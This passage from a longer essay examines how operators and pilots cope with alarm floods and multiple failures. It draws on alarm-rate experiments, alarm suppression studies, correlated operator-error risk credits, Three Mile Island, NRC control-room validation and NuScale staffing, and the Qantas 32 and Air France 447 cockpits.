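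We would expect a queue at that rate. Thirty alarms in ten minutes means a new one every 20 seconds. An operator who handles them one at a time and spends 26 seconds on each would finish about 23 in ten minutes, leaving seven. After an hour, about 40 alarms would be waiting. At Milford Haven, even if the two operators had split the final 275 alarms evenly, each would have had about 125 in ten minutes, more than four times the rate at which the professionals began to fall behind.

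The professionals also repeated part of the students' experiment. At ten alarms in ten minutes the two groups performed about the same, but at twenty the professionals were about twice as fast. A company that compares its experienced and inexperienced operators on a quiet day would therefore see little difference and could wrongly conclude that either group could handle an upset.

Four in five of the professionals preferred the display grouped by priority, but it helped them less than it had helped the students. This may be because of differences in skill, or because the two groups saw different mixes of alarms. The students got equal numbers of high-, medium- and low-priority alarms, so a run of ten included about three high-priority ones. The professionals got the mix that the standards recommend, with only 5% at high priority, so even a run of 30 included one or two. Grouping by priority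 helps little when so few alarms are urgent. It would not have helped much at Milford Haven either, because most of the alarms there would have been in the high-priority group.

Chemical Processing concludes from these results that the published limits are conservative. That conclusion is fair for a person whose only job is to answer alarms. The researchers deliberately left out the operator's other work, such as adjusting the process, talking to colleagues and keeping records, so their results are an upper limit on what an operator can handle. They scored how quickly and accurately people answered alarms, but in a cascade the operator also has to work out what is causing the alarms, which can take much longer than answering any one of them.

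### Reading alarms and acting on them

People can read alarms much faster than they can act on them. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues asked 45 non-operators to sort messages from a real power station. As the messages scrolled up a screen, participants decided whether each was one of four target alarms. When they had time to spare, they also judged whether pairs of rotated figures matched, a task that stood in for the background work of monitoring a plant.

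A new message arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and the targets made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the messages. Participants detected targets less well at one message a second than at the two slower rates, which did not differ from each other. The share of targets made no significant difference. Stanton and colleagues took this to mean that how fast messages arrive matters more than what share of them are irrelevant.

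The result for speed is more convincing than the result for share of targets, because only 15 people were tested at each share and the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Participants also didn't have to act on the alarms they found. One message every four seconds is 150 in ten minutes, five times the rate at which professional operators began to fall behind in the pipeline study. Hollywell and Marshall's 1994 experiment, which Stanton and colleagues cite, used a more realistic simulation and found much the same. Control-room operators were comfortable with 15 messages a minute if they had no other tasks. An alarm limit based on how fast people can read messages will therefore be far too high for operators who also have to respond to them.

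When software removes irrelevant alarms, the relevant ones normally become a larger share of the total, and alarms arrive more slowly. The results of Stanton and colleagues suggest that any benefit comes from the slower rate. Once alarms arrive slowly enough to read comfortably, removing more should make no further difference to whether people spot the important ones.

### Whether suppression removes useful information

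Engineers can reduce the number of alarms by delaying an alarm briefly, so that a reading hovering around its limit doesn't trigger it repeatedly. They can also restrict an alarm to certain operating states, so that a pump stopped deliberately doesn't trigger a low-flow alarm. More ambitious software analyses a group of alarms and shows only the probable cause.

Stanton and colleagues object that all of this can deprive operators of information. Experienced operators can use even alarms that require no action to judge how far a disturbance has spread and in what order things went wrong. They cite a 1989 study by Sanquist and Fujita in which a new display cut alarms by 80%. Operators using it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. A 1985 study by Baker and colleagues also failed to show that logical alarm reduction improved performance.

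Sanquist and Fujita suggested that the extra actions might reflect better diagnosis. That is possible, but it does not explain why a better diagnosis should take longer to produce results. Their new display also coloured alarms differently, so suppression may not have caused the difference. However, the operators may have used few of the alarms that suppression removes. Stanton and colleagues themselves cite research from 1972 in which seven alarms appeared together and skilled operators never seemed to use more than four, and often used one.

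*Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* (Simonson, Keebler and colleagues, 2022) reports a more recent test. Eleven qualified operators worked on a high-fidelity simulator of an ethylene plant, with different alarm designs and with or without software that carried out much of the emergency procedure. Both alarm management and automation affected workload and performance taken together.

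*How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?*, a Chemical Processing article by members of the same team, gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment, though it describes four scenarios and two alarm designs, while the journal abstract lists six scenarios and three designs. A refrigeration compressor tripped, and the operator had to isolate that part of the plant. When the operator tried to close one of the valves, the display showed it as closed, but it stayed open in the simulated plant. Milford Haven's operators had the reverse problem, a shut valve that appeared open.

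Each scenario produced about 250 alarms without alarm reduction, and about five when the alarms adapted to the state of the plant. Operators reported a much lower workload with five alarms, but they sent about the same amount of material to the flare. The researchers totalled the flaring from the first alarm until the operator identified the faulty valve, so the total depends heavily on how long that took. The reduction therefore seems neither to have helped operators much in finding the hidden fault nor to have done much harm.

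Automation did reduce flaring as well as workload. It cut the operator's moves from about 120 to about eight. This may have reduced flaring by leaving more time to look for the valve, but the software may also have reduced it simply by isolating the plant more smoothly. Unlike a crew in a real accident, the operators knew that a valve would fail, because the researchers had told them in advance. The experiment therefore could not test whether fewer alarms help someone who has no reason to suspect a second fault.

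This is encouraging evidence against the objection, but 11 operators at one plant are too few to settle it. Suppression is most dangerous when there are two unrelated faults. Suppose a pump trips and the software hides the low-flow alarm downstream because low flow is an obvious consequence. If the line is also leaking, the operator loses a sign of the leak, because whoever wrote the rule assumed there would be only one fault.

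A plant can reduce this danger by keeping suppressed alarms on a separate list that operators can check when they doubt the software's explanation. EEMUA's 2024 guide has sections on both suppressed alarms and the full alarm list. But a separate list helps only if the operator has the time and a reason to open it. Stanton and colleagues would put more effort into deciding which conditions deserve an alarm and into displays that show alarms side by side, so operators do not have to catch each one as it scrolls past. Neither measure requires software to infer which fault is present.

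### The credit for answering an alarm

Alarm limits matter beyond the control room because process-safety analysts count on operators responding to alarms when they estimate how often an accident will happen. They multiply the frequency of the initiating failure by the probability that each protection fails. Suppose a tank's level control fails once in ten years. If an alarm warns the operator, and the alarm and operator together fail one time in ten, the tank should overflow about once in a hundred years.

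An ordinary alarm is usually assumed to fail one time in ten. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, which tells British inspectors what to expect, lets a company claim that such an alarm reduces risk by a factor of up to ten. If the company claims more, the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses count as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a stricter standard. The factor of ten is a ceiling, and a company still has to justify claiming it, because HSE does not specify how reliable a particular operator will be. A Digital Refining white paper on alarm standards warns that some plants assume an unrealistic probability of operator failure, especially where alarm rates have exceeded the manageable maximum.

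Suppose the tank has a second alarm at a higher level, which the same operator must also answer. An analyst who multiplies the two credits calculates that both will fail one time in a hundred, so the tank should overflow only once in a thousand years. This is correct only if missing the first alarm doesn't make the operator more likely to miss the second. In a flood of alarms it very likely does, because whatever kept the operator from answering the first is probably still happening.

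Let *f* be the share of occasions when the level control fails during an alarm flood. Let the operator miss each tank alarm with probability *a* in a flood and *b* at other times. Then

$$P(\text{one alarm missed}) = fa+(1-f)b$$

$$P(\text{both missed}) = fa^2+(1-f)b^2$$

The second formula still assumes that the two misses are independent within a flood and within a calm period. An operator might, for example, miss 82% of alarms in a flood and 2% at other times.

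| Share of control failures that occur in a flood | Chance of missing one given alarm | Chance of missing both | Tank overflows about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.04% | 25,000 years |
| 10% | 10% | 6.8% | 150 years |
| 50% | 42% | 34% | 30 years |
| 100% | 82% | 67% | 15 years |

In the second row, the operator misses each alarm one time in ten, exactly as the analyst assumed. But the operator misses both in 6.8% of cases, almost seven times the 1% that the analyst gets by multiplying the two rates. An operator who has missed the first alarm will miss the second 68% of the time, so the second alarm makes an overflow only about one and a half times rarer, instead of ten times. Human-reliability specialists have formulas for this kind of dependence, which raise the chance of a second error after a first.

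The lower rows show that the credit for even a single alarm may be too generous. A control failure is more likely to coincide with an alarm flood if the same disturbance causes both, as the storm did at Milford Haven. An estimate of how often operators miss alarms in normal operation would be little help in predicting how often they miss them during a flood.

Two credits can also fail together even when the operator is paying attention. Suppose alarms for two different hazards each require a six-minute response within ten minutes. In separate tests, the operator finishes every time with four minutes to spare. If the alarms sound together, the operator finishes the second response after 12 minutes, two minutes too late. The company could not discover this problem by testing the alarms separately, however often it repeated the tests.

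An analyst can credit a second protection separately when it doesn't depend on the same person's time and attention. An automatic shut-off on the tank, with its own sensor and valve, would still work during an alarm flood. If it failed one time in ten, independently of the operator, the overflow rate in the second row would fall to once in a thousand years, the rate the analyst had wanted. A second operator might also help, but Milford Haven already had two, and the same alarm flood reached both.

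## Three Mile Island and the testing of nuclear control rooms

Fifteen years before Milford Haven, a misleading valve indication and a flood of alarms kept a crew at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania from correctly diagnosing an accident. The accident, on 28 March 1979, badly damaged the reactor core. Afterwards the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made emergency procedures less dependent on a correct diagnosis. It later expected developers of new control rooms to test them with real crews.

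### The first minutes

Just after four in the morning, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Without it, the generators would soon stop carrying heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and after eight seconds the control rods dropped and stopped the nuclear reaction. So far, the plant had worked as designed. The fuel still needed cooling, because radioactive decay kept producing about 6% of the earlier heat.

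The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident. It stuck open, and coolant drained through it for two hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had shut.

At the same time, an unrelated fault was keeping emergency water from the steam generators. The emergency pumps had started, but a valve was closed on each of the two lines. After 14 seconds, an operator noticed that the pumps were running but missed the two lights that showed the valves were closed. One of the lights was under a maintenance tag. Workers had closed both valves for a test two days earlier and may never have reopened them. The crew found the closed valves eight minutes into the accident and opened them. The delay did not significantly affect the damage, but the closed valves gave the crew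 a real fault to deal with that did not explain their main problem.

About 100 alarms went off within minutes. Two operators, Edward Frederick and Craig Faust, were in the control room, and two supervisors soon joined them. Faust told the commission that investigated the accident, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." He said it gave them no useful information.

### A wrong explanation with evidence for it

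The crew thought that the cooling circuit held too much water because the level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the circuit, with steam at the top that cushions changes in pressure. They had learned in training never to let the circuit fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. They therefore worried about overfilling it while the reactor was losing its coolant.

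Two minutes into the accident, large pumps automatically began to inject about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, Frederick shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The coolant soon began to boil. Steam in the reactor pushed water into the pressurizer, so the water level there rose further, which seemed to confirm the crew's explanation.

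Over the next hour and a half, the crew either explained away each sign of a leak or did not understand it.

| What the crew observed | How they understood it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Power to the relief valve off | The valve had closed | The valve had stuck open |
| High water level in the pressurizer | Too much water in the circuit | Steam was pushing water out of the reactor |
| Hot drain pipe below the relief valve | A known small leak, or leftover heat | Coolant was escaping through the valve |
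| Water collecting in the containment building | Source unknown | It was the escaped coolant |
| Violent shaking of the main coolant pumps | The pumps might be damaged | They were pumping steam as well as water |

The drain pipe's temperature readings show how one fault can mask another. One written procedure gave a pipe temperature of 200°F (93°C) as a sign that the relief valve was open, and another told operators to close a backup valve at 130°F (54°C). But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the crew were used to readings near 200°F and dismissed a temperature that reached 285°F (141°C).

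The alarm system relied on the crew to pick out the few important alarms from about a hundred and combine them with temperatures, pressures and water levels to work out that coolant was escaping. The panel's designers also relied on the crew to remember that the valve light showed whether the valve was receiving power rather than its position, although the two normally matched. The crew said later that they had never met this combination of events in the plant or in simulator training.

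The crew could have saved the core without finding the stuck valve. The plant lost about 32,000 gallons of coolant in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 a minute, and the injection pumps could supply about three times that. The comparison is rough, since coolant would have escaped faster at a higher pressure, but the investigators also concluded that if the crew had left the pumps running, the accident would have been little more than an inconvenience to the plant's owner.

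### Acting before the diagnosis

One of the NRC's first measures required every plant to add a shift technical adviser to each crew by January 1980. The adviser needed an engineering degree or the equivalent and would help the supervisor assess an accident. The accident at Three Mile Island gave some support to the idea that an outsider can question a crew's explanation. At about six in the morning, the reactor manufacturer's representative asked by telephone whether anyone had closed the backup valve, and the crew closed it at 6.22. It isn't clear that his question prompted them, because Frederick once credited a supervisor from the next shift and another time said they had run out of other ideas.

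The NRC also wanted better emergency procedures. An NRC evaluation published by the reactor developer NuScale Power (2021) lists symptom-based procedures among the long-term improvements that followed the accident. With an event-based procedure, the crew decides which accident is happening, such as a broken pipe, and then opens the instructions for it, so a wrong diagnosis leads the crew to follow the wrong instructions. A symptom-based procedure starts from conditions the crew can check directly, such as whether water covers the core and whether something is carrying its heat away. The crew restores whichever of these is failing and can look for the cause later.

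If the crew at Three Mile Island had been told to keep injecting water until the pressure recovered and the coolant was well below its boiling point, they would have left the pumps on, whatever they thought was wrong. The same instruction would work with two unrelated faults, as long as the remedy for one didn't make the other worse.

Symptom-based procedures still depend on the crew believing the symptoms. The instruction to close the backup valve at 130°F was already symptom-based, and it failed because everyone was used to the pipe being hot. The NRC describes another difficulty in NUREG-0711, its guide to reviewing the human side of control-room design, last revised in 2012. When a tube breaks in a steam generator, the main sign is radioactivity in the steam circuit. If the radiation monitors have also failed, the crew sees only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could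 have other causes. They can treat these symptoms, but to recognise the broken tube they may have to work out which combinations of failures would produce them.

### A crew with false readings

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories used a full-scale simulator at Idaho National Laboratory to test how a cyber-attack that falsified indicators would affect operators (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019, *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*). Two operators, one reading out procedures and the other carrying them out, faced two kinds of coolant leak. They faced each kind once with true indications and twice with some indicators falsely showing normal conditions. The researchers modelled one of the leaks, a relief valve stuck open, on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

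The core had enough cooling in all six runs. The operators' ratings of their workload and performance did not differ significantly between true and false indications. They said their job was to follow the procedures and that diagnosis generally came after the plant was stable. On the first day they tried to work out what was happening, but then decided this was unrealistic and followed the procedures. They noticed that some readings did not fit, and once joked that it could be a cyber-attack.

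This is what symptom-based procedures are supposed to achieve, and the operators considered some of the false indicators important for choosing what to do. But with only one crew, the lack of a significant difference means very little. Automatic safety systems also acted during the runs, so we can't tell how much of the success was due to the operators. They may have had enough true readings left to find the right procedure, and a more thorough deception might have led them to a wrong one. Adams and colleagues call the work a pilot and recommend testing more and larger crews.

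### How the NRC has control rooms tested

NUREG-0711 covers design, staffing, procedures and training, and ends with checks on the finished control room. The developer first checks that every task has the displays and controls it needs, and that these meet human-factors guidelines. Crews then run scenarios on a simulator of the whole control room, a step called integrated system validation. This is done partly to test the assumptions about operators in the plant's risk analysis, in which human-reliability specialists have estimated how likely crews are to carry out important actions.

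Nobody can test every situation, so the NRC asks the developer to choose a sample along three dimensions:

- **Plant conditions:** normal operation, equipment trips and accidents; failures of sensors, alarms and displays; and a failure that disables the control electronics during an accident.
- **Tasks:** actions that matter most to risk, tasks that have caused trouble in other plants, and problems that no detailed procedure covers.
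- **Circumstances that make people err:** heavy workload, fatigue, and a sudden rush of signals after a long quiet period.

The developer should also include situations designed to cause mistakes, to see whether the crew can recover. The NRC warns against filling the sample with easy scenarios, "textbook" accidents or cases in which everyone expects success. The list has no separate category for unrelated equipment faults. A developer can combine several difficulties in one scenario, and the tube rupture with failed monitors is an obvious candidate. But a developer could also cover much of the list with scenarios that each have one main fault.

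The simulator should match the real control room down to its noise, lighting and data delays. The participants should be licensed operators, and the developer may not use its own designers, people from earlier evaluations or crews picked for their skill. Participants train as ordinary operators would until their performance is stable, without rehearsing the test scenarios. Some tests should use the smallest crew allowed on a shift.

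For each scenario, the developer sets out in advance what it will measure and what counts as acceptable. The measures cover the state of the plant, the crew's speed and accuracy, their understanding of the situation, and their workload. The criteria can come from engineering calculations, an existing control room that the regulator accepts, or expert judgement. Some measures are pass-or-fail, and if a crew fails one, the developer must resolve the problem before the NRC accepts the design. The other measures only help to explain what happened.

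There is no common pass mark and no minimum number of crews. The developer proposes the scenarios and criteria, and NRC staff review them. The people who run the validation must never have worked on the design, but they may work for the same company. The NRC acknowledges that testers who expect success may give hints or grade generously, and that participants may want the design to pass or may try harder because someone is watching. It refers developers to *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) for a fuller discussion of these biases.

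A more realistic simulator would not remove these problems. Operators in a test know that something is about to go wrong, so the test is a poor measure of whether they would notice it on an uneventful night. They also lose no production when they shut the simulated plant down. The NRC mentions this lack of conflict between production and safety as a possible limitation, and at Milford Haven staff had tried to keep a unit running during the upset. Developers should allow a margin because real performance "may be slightly more variable" than performance in the test, though the difference seems likely to be larger for a fault that nobody thought to include in the sample.

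### Twelve reactors and three operators

NuScale Power used this kind of test to argue for a much smaller crew. It designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors, called modules, and one control room. The NRC's staffing rules did not cover control rooms that run more than two reactors, and they required a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor, so the plant could have needed 12 operators. In 2015 the company proposed six licensed operators, and the NRC accepted that number in its review of the design. The company then proposed three, two of them senior operators, and no separate technical adviser.

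A crew that small must be able to cope when several modules need attention at once. Unrelated upsets would seldom overlap. If each of the 12 modules has one upset a year that occupies the crew for eight hours, there is about a 1% chance that the crew is still handling one upset when another begins. With 12 upsets a year, that makes one overlap roughly every eight years. A common-cause event, such as the loss of the outside power supply, is a harder test of staffing because it could disturb all 12 modules in the same second.

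NuScale responds that its modules don't need immediate attention. An operator can easily shut one down and leave it to cool without pumps, and the crew doesn't have to act for 72 hours in any accident the design has to withstand. If each module needed ten minutes of work, three people could deal with all 12 in 40 minutes. They could also shut down a second troubled module before they understood what was wrong with the first. The maritime students in the Dutch experiment could have gained time in a similar way by stabilising a second subsystem, but tended not to, so it is worth testing whether trained crews do.

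NuScale tested crews of six and three on its simulator in Oregon. Two six-person crews faced design-basis accidents (the ones the plant must be built to withstand), more extreme events, upsets in several modules and a large-scale loss of displays. Two three-person crews faced three new scenarios drawn from the same range. The company measured whether the crews finished tasks in time, their workload and how well they understood the situation. The three-person crews met every criterion, and the tests revealed no high-priority design problems. NRC staff audited the scenarios and checked that participants had not seen results from the pilot tests.

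Two crews and three scenarios give at most six runs, too few to rule out an appreciable failure rate. The results also don't show how close a crew of three is to its limit, because crews of six and three both passed. The better argument for three operators is the 72 hours, which depends more on engineering than on how fast people work. That argument fails if one event can disable the cooling or the protection systems of several modules at once, or if the displays wrongly show that all is well.

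In its 2021 letter *NuScale Topical Report*, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, supported the plan but called it a major departure from decades of practice that could set a strong precedent. The committee planned to revisit the independence of each module's protection and display systems when a company applied to build a plant. It also warned that operators might become overconfident in the computer interface, and asked for drills that include confusing partial failures as well as complete ones, such as a blank display, which are easier to notice.

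NuScale justified removing the separate adviser by citing better displays, less reliance on operator action and better-qualified senior operators, according to a paper that the NRC staff sent to the commissioners. The NRC had allowed a senior operator to double as adviser since 1985, and preferred that arrangement, though it later praised the separate adviser's independent assessments. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted NuScale's case but recommended adding independent engineering expertise during the first start-up, until operators had experience with several modules. One member, Dennis Bley, attached a separate paper on the value of an independent adviser, though the committee did not describe it as a dissent in its letter.

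The NRC approved the three-operator plan in May 2021. Before running a plant with three operators, a company must still apply for an exemption from the staffing rules and show that its control room has the alarms, displays and links to procedures that the tests relied on. The NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* lists the plan among the documents for NuScale's later US460 design. In its review of that design, the NRC found the process for designing the control room sound, although the human-factors work was not yet complete.

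### Staffing rules for advanced reactors

Exemptions make sense for one unusual plant but are a clumsy way to regulate many. In October 2024 the NRC proposed Part 53, rules for advanced reactors that would replace the fixed staffing table with a staffing plan written by the applicant. The applicant would have to show, with human-factors analysis, that the number and qualifications of its operators were sufficient, and explain how the crew could get engineering expertise when needed. The proposal would also create a simpler operator licence for plants that could meet their safety requirements without human action.

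A fixed staffing table is crude, but it gives the regulator a minimum that does not depend on the applicant's own analysis. If the applicant proposes the crew size, a weak set of scenarios can lead to a crew that is too small. The regulator therefore has to look much more closely at which simultaneous failures the applicant considered and whether crews of the proposed size were tested on them.

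## Qantas flight 32 and the design of cockpit failure lists

On 4 November 2010, an engine of Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst about four minutes after take-off from Singapore. Five pilots were in the cockpit, which Airbus had designed for two. They spent about 50 minutes working through the failure messages and landed safely, with nobody on board hurt. The year before, the crew of Air France flight 447 had less than five minutes between the first sign of trouble and hitting the sea, and all 228 people on board died. Both aircraft had a display that sorted failures by urgency, so comparing the two flights helps to separate the effect of such a list from that of the circumstances.

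### One burst disc and 650 damaged wires

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the Qantas flight in *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013). Oil leaked from a cracked pipe inside the engine and caught fire. The heat separated a turbine disc from its shaft, and the disc sped up until it burst. Fragments tore through the left wing and the underside of the fuselage, damaging about 650 wires. Some of the wires under the fuselage were backups for wires in the wing, so the systems that relied on them lost both routes.

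Manufacturers must show that they have minimised the danger from a burst disc. Airbus used an accepted method that considers one large fragment, one medium-sized fragment and a limited share of the small ones, each as a separate scenario. On flight 32, several fragments took different paths through the aircraft, and the damage exceeded what the method predicts. Treating the scenarios separately is a simplification, much like analysing faults one at a time.

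The definition also relies on the crew. The aircraft must be able to keep flying and land without "exceptional pilot skill or strength", but the crew's workload may increase considerably. The definition doesn't quantify that increase.

The crew had lost one of the two hydraulic systems, two generators, the slats that help the wing at low speed, much of the braking and the ability to dump fuel. They still had three engines, a working autopilot and an aircraft that responded to the controls. The ATSB lists the effects of the failure under nine headings, from hydraulic power to fire protection, and Flight Safety Australia's *The lessons of history* counts 21 of the aircraft's 22 systems as damaged. Neither number shows much about what the crew could still use.

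### What the display did

The A380's warning function, ECAM (electronic centralised aircraft monitoring), ranks failures by urgency and shows the checklist for the most urgent one. The crew finish that checklist before starting the next, unless a more urgent failure displaces it, which should help prevent cognitive lockup. One pilot flies while the other reads out each step, carries it out and marks it complete.

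Counts of the checklists vary. Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2016) cites an estimate of more than 120 by the captain, Richard de Crespigny. Airplane Geeks Podcast's *QF32 A380 Uncontained Engine Failure* gives a hundred in the air and more on the ground. Any count depends on whether it includes repeats. Nearly all the early warnings cleared within half a minute of the first one and came back 27 seconds later. A reset of the fuel computers also brought back procedures that the crew had already completed.

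If the crew worked through 120 checklists in 50 minutes, they averaged one every 25 seconds, or 24 in ten minutes. That rate would be hard to cope with by the standard in EEMUA's guide for refineries. But ECAM kept the checklists in a queue, so the crew could make them wait, which the operators at Milford Haven could not do with their alarms. At one point the crew kept the fuel system's page open for eight minutes while they tried to understand the damage before acting on it.

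The ATSB found from computer records that the crew cleared the list 36 minutes after the first message. They then spent seven minutes reviewing the state of the aircraft, which may be why their own estimate of the time was longer. They landed an hour and 46 minutes after the first message. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and the crew spent so long on the ground afterwards that it recorded over the early part of the emergency. Their thoughts and discussions while working through the list are therefore known mainly from their memories.

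The first message was for an overheating turbine, and neither it nor any later message described a burst disc. The checklist for the overheating turbine called for the crew to reduce that engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. A fire warning appeared for a second or two, and the 30 seconds began again. The crew shut the engine down. While they worked through the checklists, the second officer went into the cabin to look at the damage. A passenger, also a Qantas pilot, pointed out that the tail camera view on the entertainment screen showed fuel streaming from the left wing.

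### Valid messages and doubtful instructions

About nine minutes after the failure, the crew noticed an upcoming message about the yellow hydraulic system. Engines 3 and 4 on the right wing powered that system, but all the damage the crew knew of was on the left, so they began to doubt the display. They called up the engine and hydraulic pages, talked it over and decided that ECAM was probably working properly.

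Airbus later told the ATSB that every message reflected an actual condition and was therefore valid. In *QF32 Book*, a page of comments on his website, de Crespigny (2012) maintains that many checklists were wrong because of failed sensors and faulty system logic. He says the crew looked for confirmation from related systems before acting on any checklist.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a valid message can come with an instruction that is wrong for the aircraft as a whole. In de Crespigny's *Technical* (2015), a reader asks about the instruction to switch off engine 4's hydraulic pumps, which would reduce the backup in the only hydraulic system still working. De Crespigny had asked everyone to think for a few seconds before he pressed the button. The records show that the crew carried out that checklist. But they refused to transfer any more fuel because they did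 not trust the damaged fuel system.

Airbus reported one case in which the aircraft's monitoring was wrong. A switch that connected a generator had opened, but the monitoring system detected it as closed, which prevented an electrical supply from being restored. Airbus planned a software change to correct this. The error resembles the misleading valve indications at Milford Haven and Three Mile Island, although on flight 32 the false indication went to a computer instead of a person.

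The landing-distance software had a different problem with multiple failures. It lengthened the estimated distance by a factor for each failed system and added a safety margin for differences in pilots' technique. It applied this margin once for each failure if the aircraft was at or below its maximum landing weight, but only once in total if the aircraft was heavier. With nine failures and a 10% margin, the margin alone would multiply the distance by about 2.4 at or below that weight and by 1.1 above it.

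The crew entered nine failures and the maximum landing weight into the landing-distance software, which gave no result because the calculated distance was longer than the runway. They then entered the aircraft's actual weight, which was 41 tonnes higher, and the software calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare, as if a heavier aircraft needed less runway. Someone had probably chosen a sensible margin for one failure without checking what happened when it was multiplied nine times. The ATSB warned that a crew who believed a calculation like the first one might delay landing or divert to another airport.

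### Five pilots and plenty of time

De Crespigny changed his approach during the flight. *Learning from Success* quotes his account of growing tired of reacting to ECAM and remembering Gene Kranz, the flight director of the damaged Apollo 13 spacecraft, who had asked what was still working. The A380's records show that most of the system pages had at first appeared automatically with the warnings, but from about 44 minutes after the failure the crew were selecting them by hand. The ATSB considers this consistent with an effort to find out which systems they had left.

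The question of what still worked was easier to answer because a landing requires only a few things, such as lift, control, wheels and brakes, while the list of failures had no obvious end. This approach resembles the symptom-based procedures that nuclear plants adopted after Three Mile Island. The pilots also checked how the aircraft handled while they still had height to spare, and again in each new configuration as they prepared to land.

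Circumstances helped the crew greatly. They had plenty of fuel despite the leak, and they circled at about 7,400 feet within easy reach of a 4,000-metre runway. The autopilot flew the aircraft while the first officer worked through the checklists. A second officer and two check captains, who were there for training and supervision, calculated the landing distance, made announcements and looked at the damage. The five pilots had over 72,000 flying hours between them.

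The ATSB concluded that the captain and first officer would probably have responded in much the same way without the other pilots. They might have taken longer or dropped less important tasks, but this would probably not have affected safety. According to Flight Safety Australia, de Crespigny believes any Qantas crew would have succeeded.

Both judgements are plausible, but nobody tested them. After the accident, Airbus connected a simulator to real A380 computers and reproduced the aircraft's condition. Pilots used it to check the handling and braking, but the investigators noted that they were not using it to examine how crews respond to ECAM. Testing ordinary two-pilot crews with the same failures would have shown how much the other three pilots mattered.

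The flight suggests that a well-trained crew can work through a very long list if the list is sorted, the aircraft remains controllable and the problems can wait. We can infer little from it about how two pilots would manage the same list in ten minutes. A flash fire burned briefly inside the left wing's fuel tank, and if it had kept burning, the crew might not have had 50 minutes for checklists. One success is also weak evidence of how often crews would succeed, since it would be unsurprising even if half of them failed.

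### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed on an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the pilots' control inputs then destabilised the aircraft, and the crew did not connect the loss of displayed airspeed with the procedure for it.

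The captain had left the cockpit to the two copilots before the trouble began. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) says that he returned about 90 seconds later, after the wings had stalled, and that the crew never diagnosed the stall. The aircraft fell from its cruising height of 35,000 feet, according to Flight Safety Foundation, and hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the probes failed.

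| | Qantas 32 | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying fault | A burst engine disc | Blocked airspeed probes |
| How it began for the crew | Two loud bangs and an engine warning | Loss of reliable airspeed and of the autopilot |
| Autopilot | Available until the final approach | Disconnected at the start |
| Pilots in the cockpit | Five | Two, then three |
| Time from first sign to landing or impact | 1 hour 46 minutes | Under 4½ minutes |

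The investigators found that the successive failure messages did not help the crew identify the blocked probes. Any display that ranks messages without connecting them has this weakness, because each message can be accurate and correctly ranked even when the list does not include the fault that links them.

The Qantas crew had the same gap in their list, but it did them little harm. They knew from the start that an engine had failed, and most of the consequences had their own checklists, which could wait until the crew reached them. The Air France crew had to pick out one procedure within seconds while flying by hand. They did not need to know about the ice to use that procedure, because losing the airspeed display was reason enough.

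These differences make it unfair to treat the two flights as a comparison of good and bad crews, and impossible to tell from accidents alone how much a better display would help. To measure that, researchers need to give the same pilots the same failures and change only the display.

### Four ways to display several failures

Regulators had known for years that cockpit design needed this kind of scrutiny. In 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people, after the crew and the autopilot worked against each other. An FAA team then produced *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996). The team included specialists from NASA and the European authorities and made 51 recommendations, according to a British parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1997).

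The team found that pilots too often had a limited understanding of what their automation could do and how it behaved. The journalist David Learmount reported that the team also criticised the lack of regulatory guidance on cockpit design. FlightGlobal lists two recommendations directly relevant to failure lists: that regulators review the standards for displaying warnings, and that they check during certification whether a design is likely to lead pilots into error.

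At that time, manufacturers still relied heavily on test pilots' opinions when choosing between designs. In *Pilot Performance During Multiple Failures* (2000), Gideon Singer and Sidney Dekker tested whether these opinions were a good guide. Eight professional pilots flew 128 simulated approaches, each with one of four failure cascades shown on one of four kinds of display.

| Display | What the software does | What it leaves to the pilot |
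|---|---|---|
| Show all | Lists every failure | Finding the failure that matters and choosing a response |
| Sort and show | Puts the failures in order of importance | Choosing a response |
| Sort and guide | Sorts the failures and shows what to do | Checking the advice and carrying it out |
| Do and show | Carries out the response and reports it | Checking that the response was right |

ECAM, as the Qantas crew used it, belongs in the third row. Singer and Dekker compared pilots' response times and errors, and guidance produced the best results, although the pilots had said beforehand that they disliked it.

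Guidance probably worked better because pilots have little attention to spare during an approach. With a plain list, the pilot has to read the messages, work out which failure caused the others and remember the right response while preparing to land. Linked checklists also saved pilots time in NASA's Orion experiment.

The pilots' dislike is also understandable. Most failures in ordinary flying come one at a time, and a list with one item needs no sorting. Pilots judging the displays from that experience would see little benefit in guidance, but they would notice that it shows them less or seems to make decisions for them. They would have few chances to learn how much a full list slows them down in a cascade of failures.

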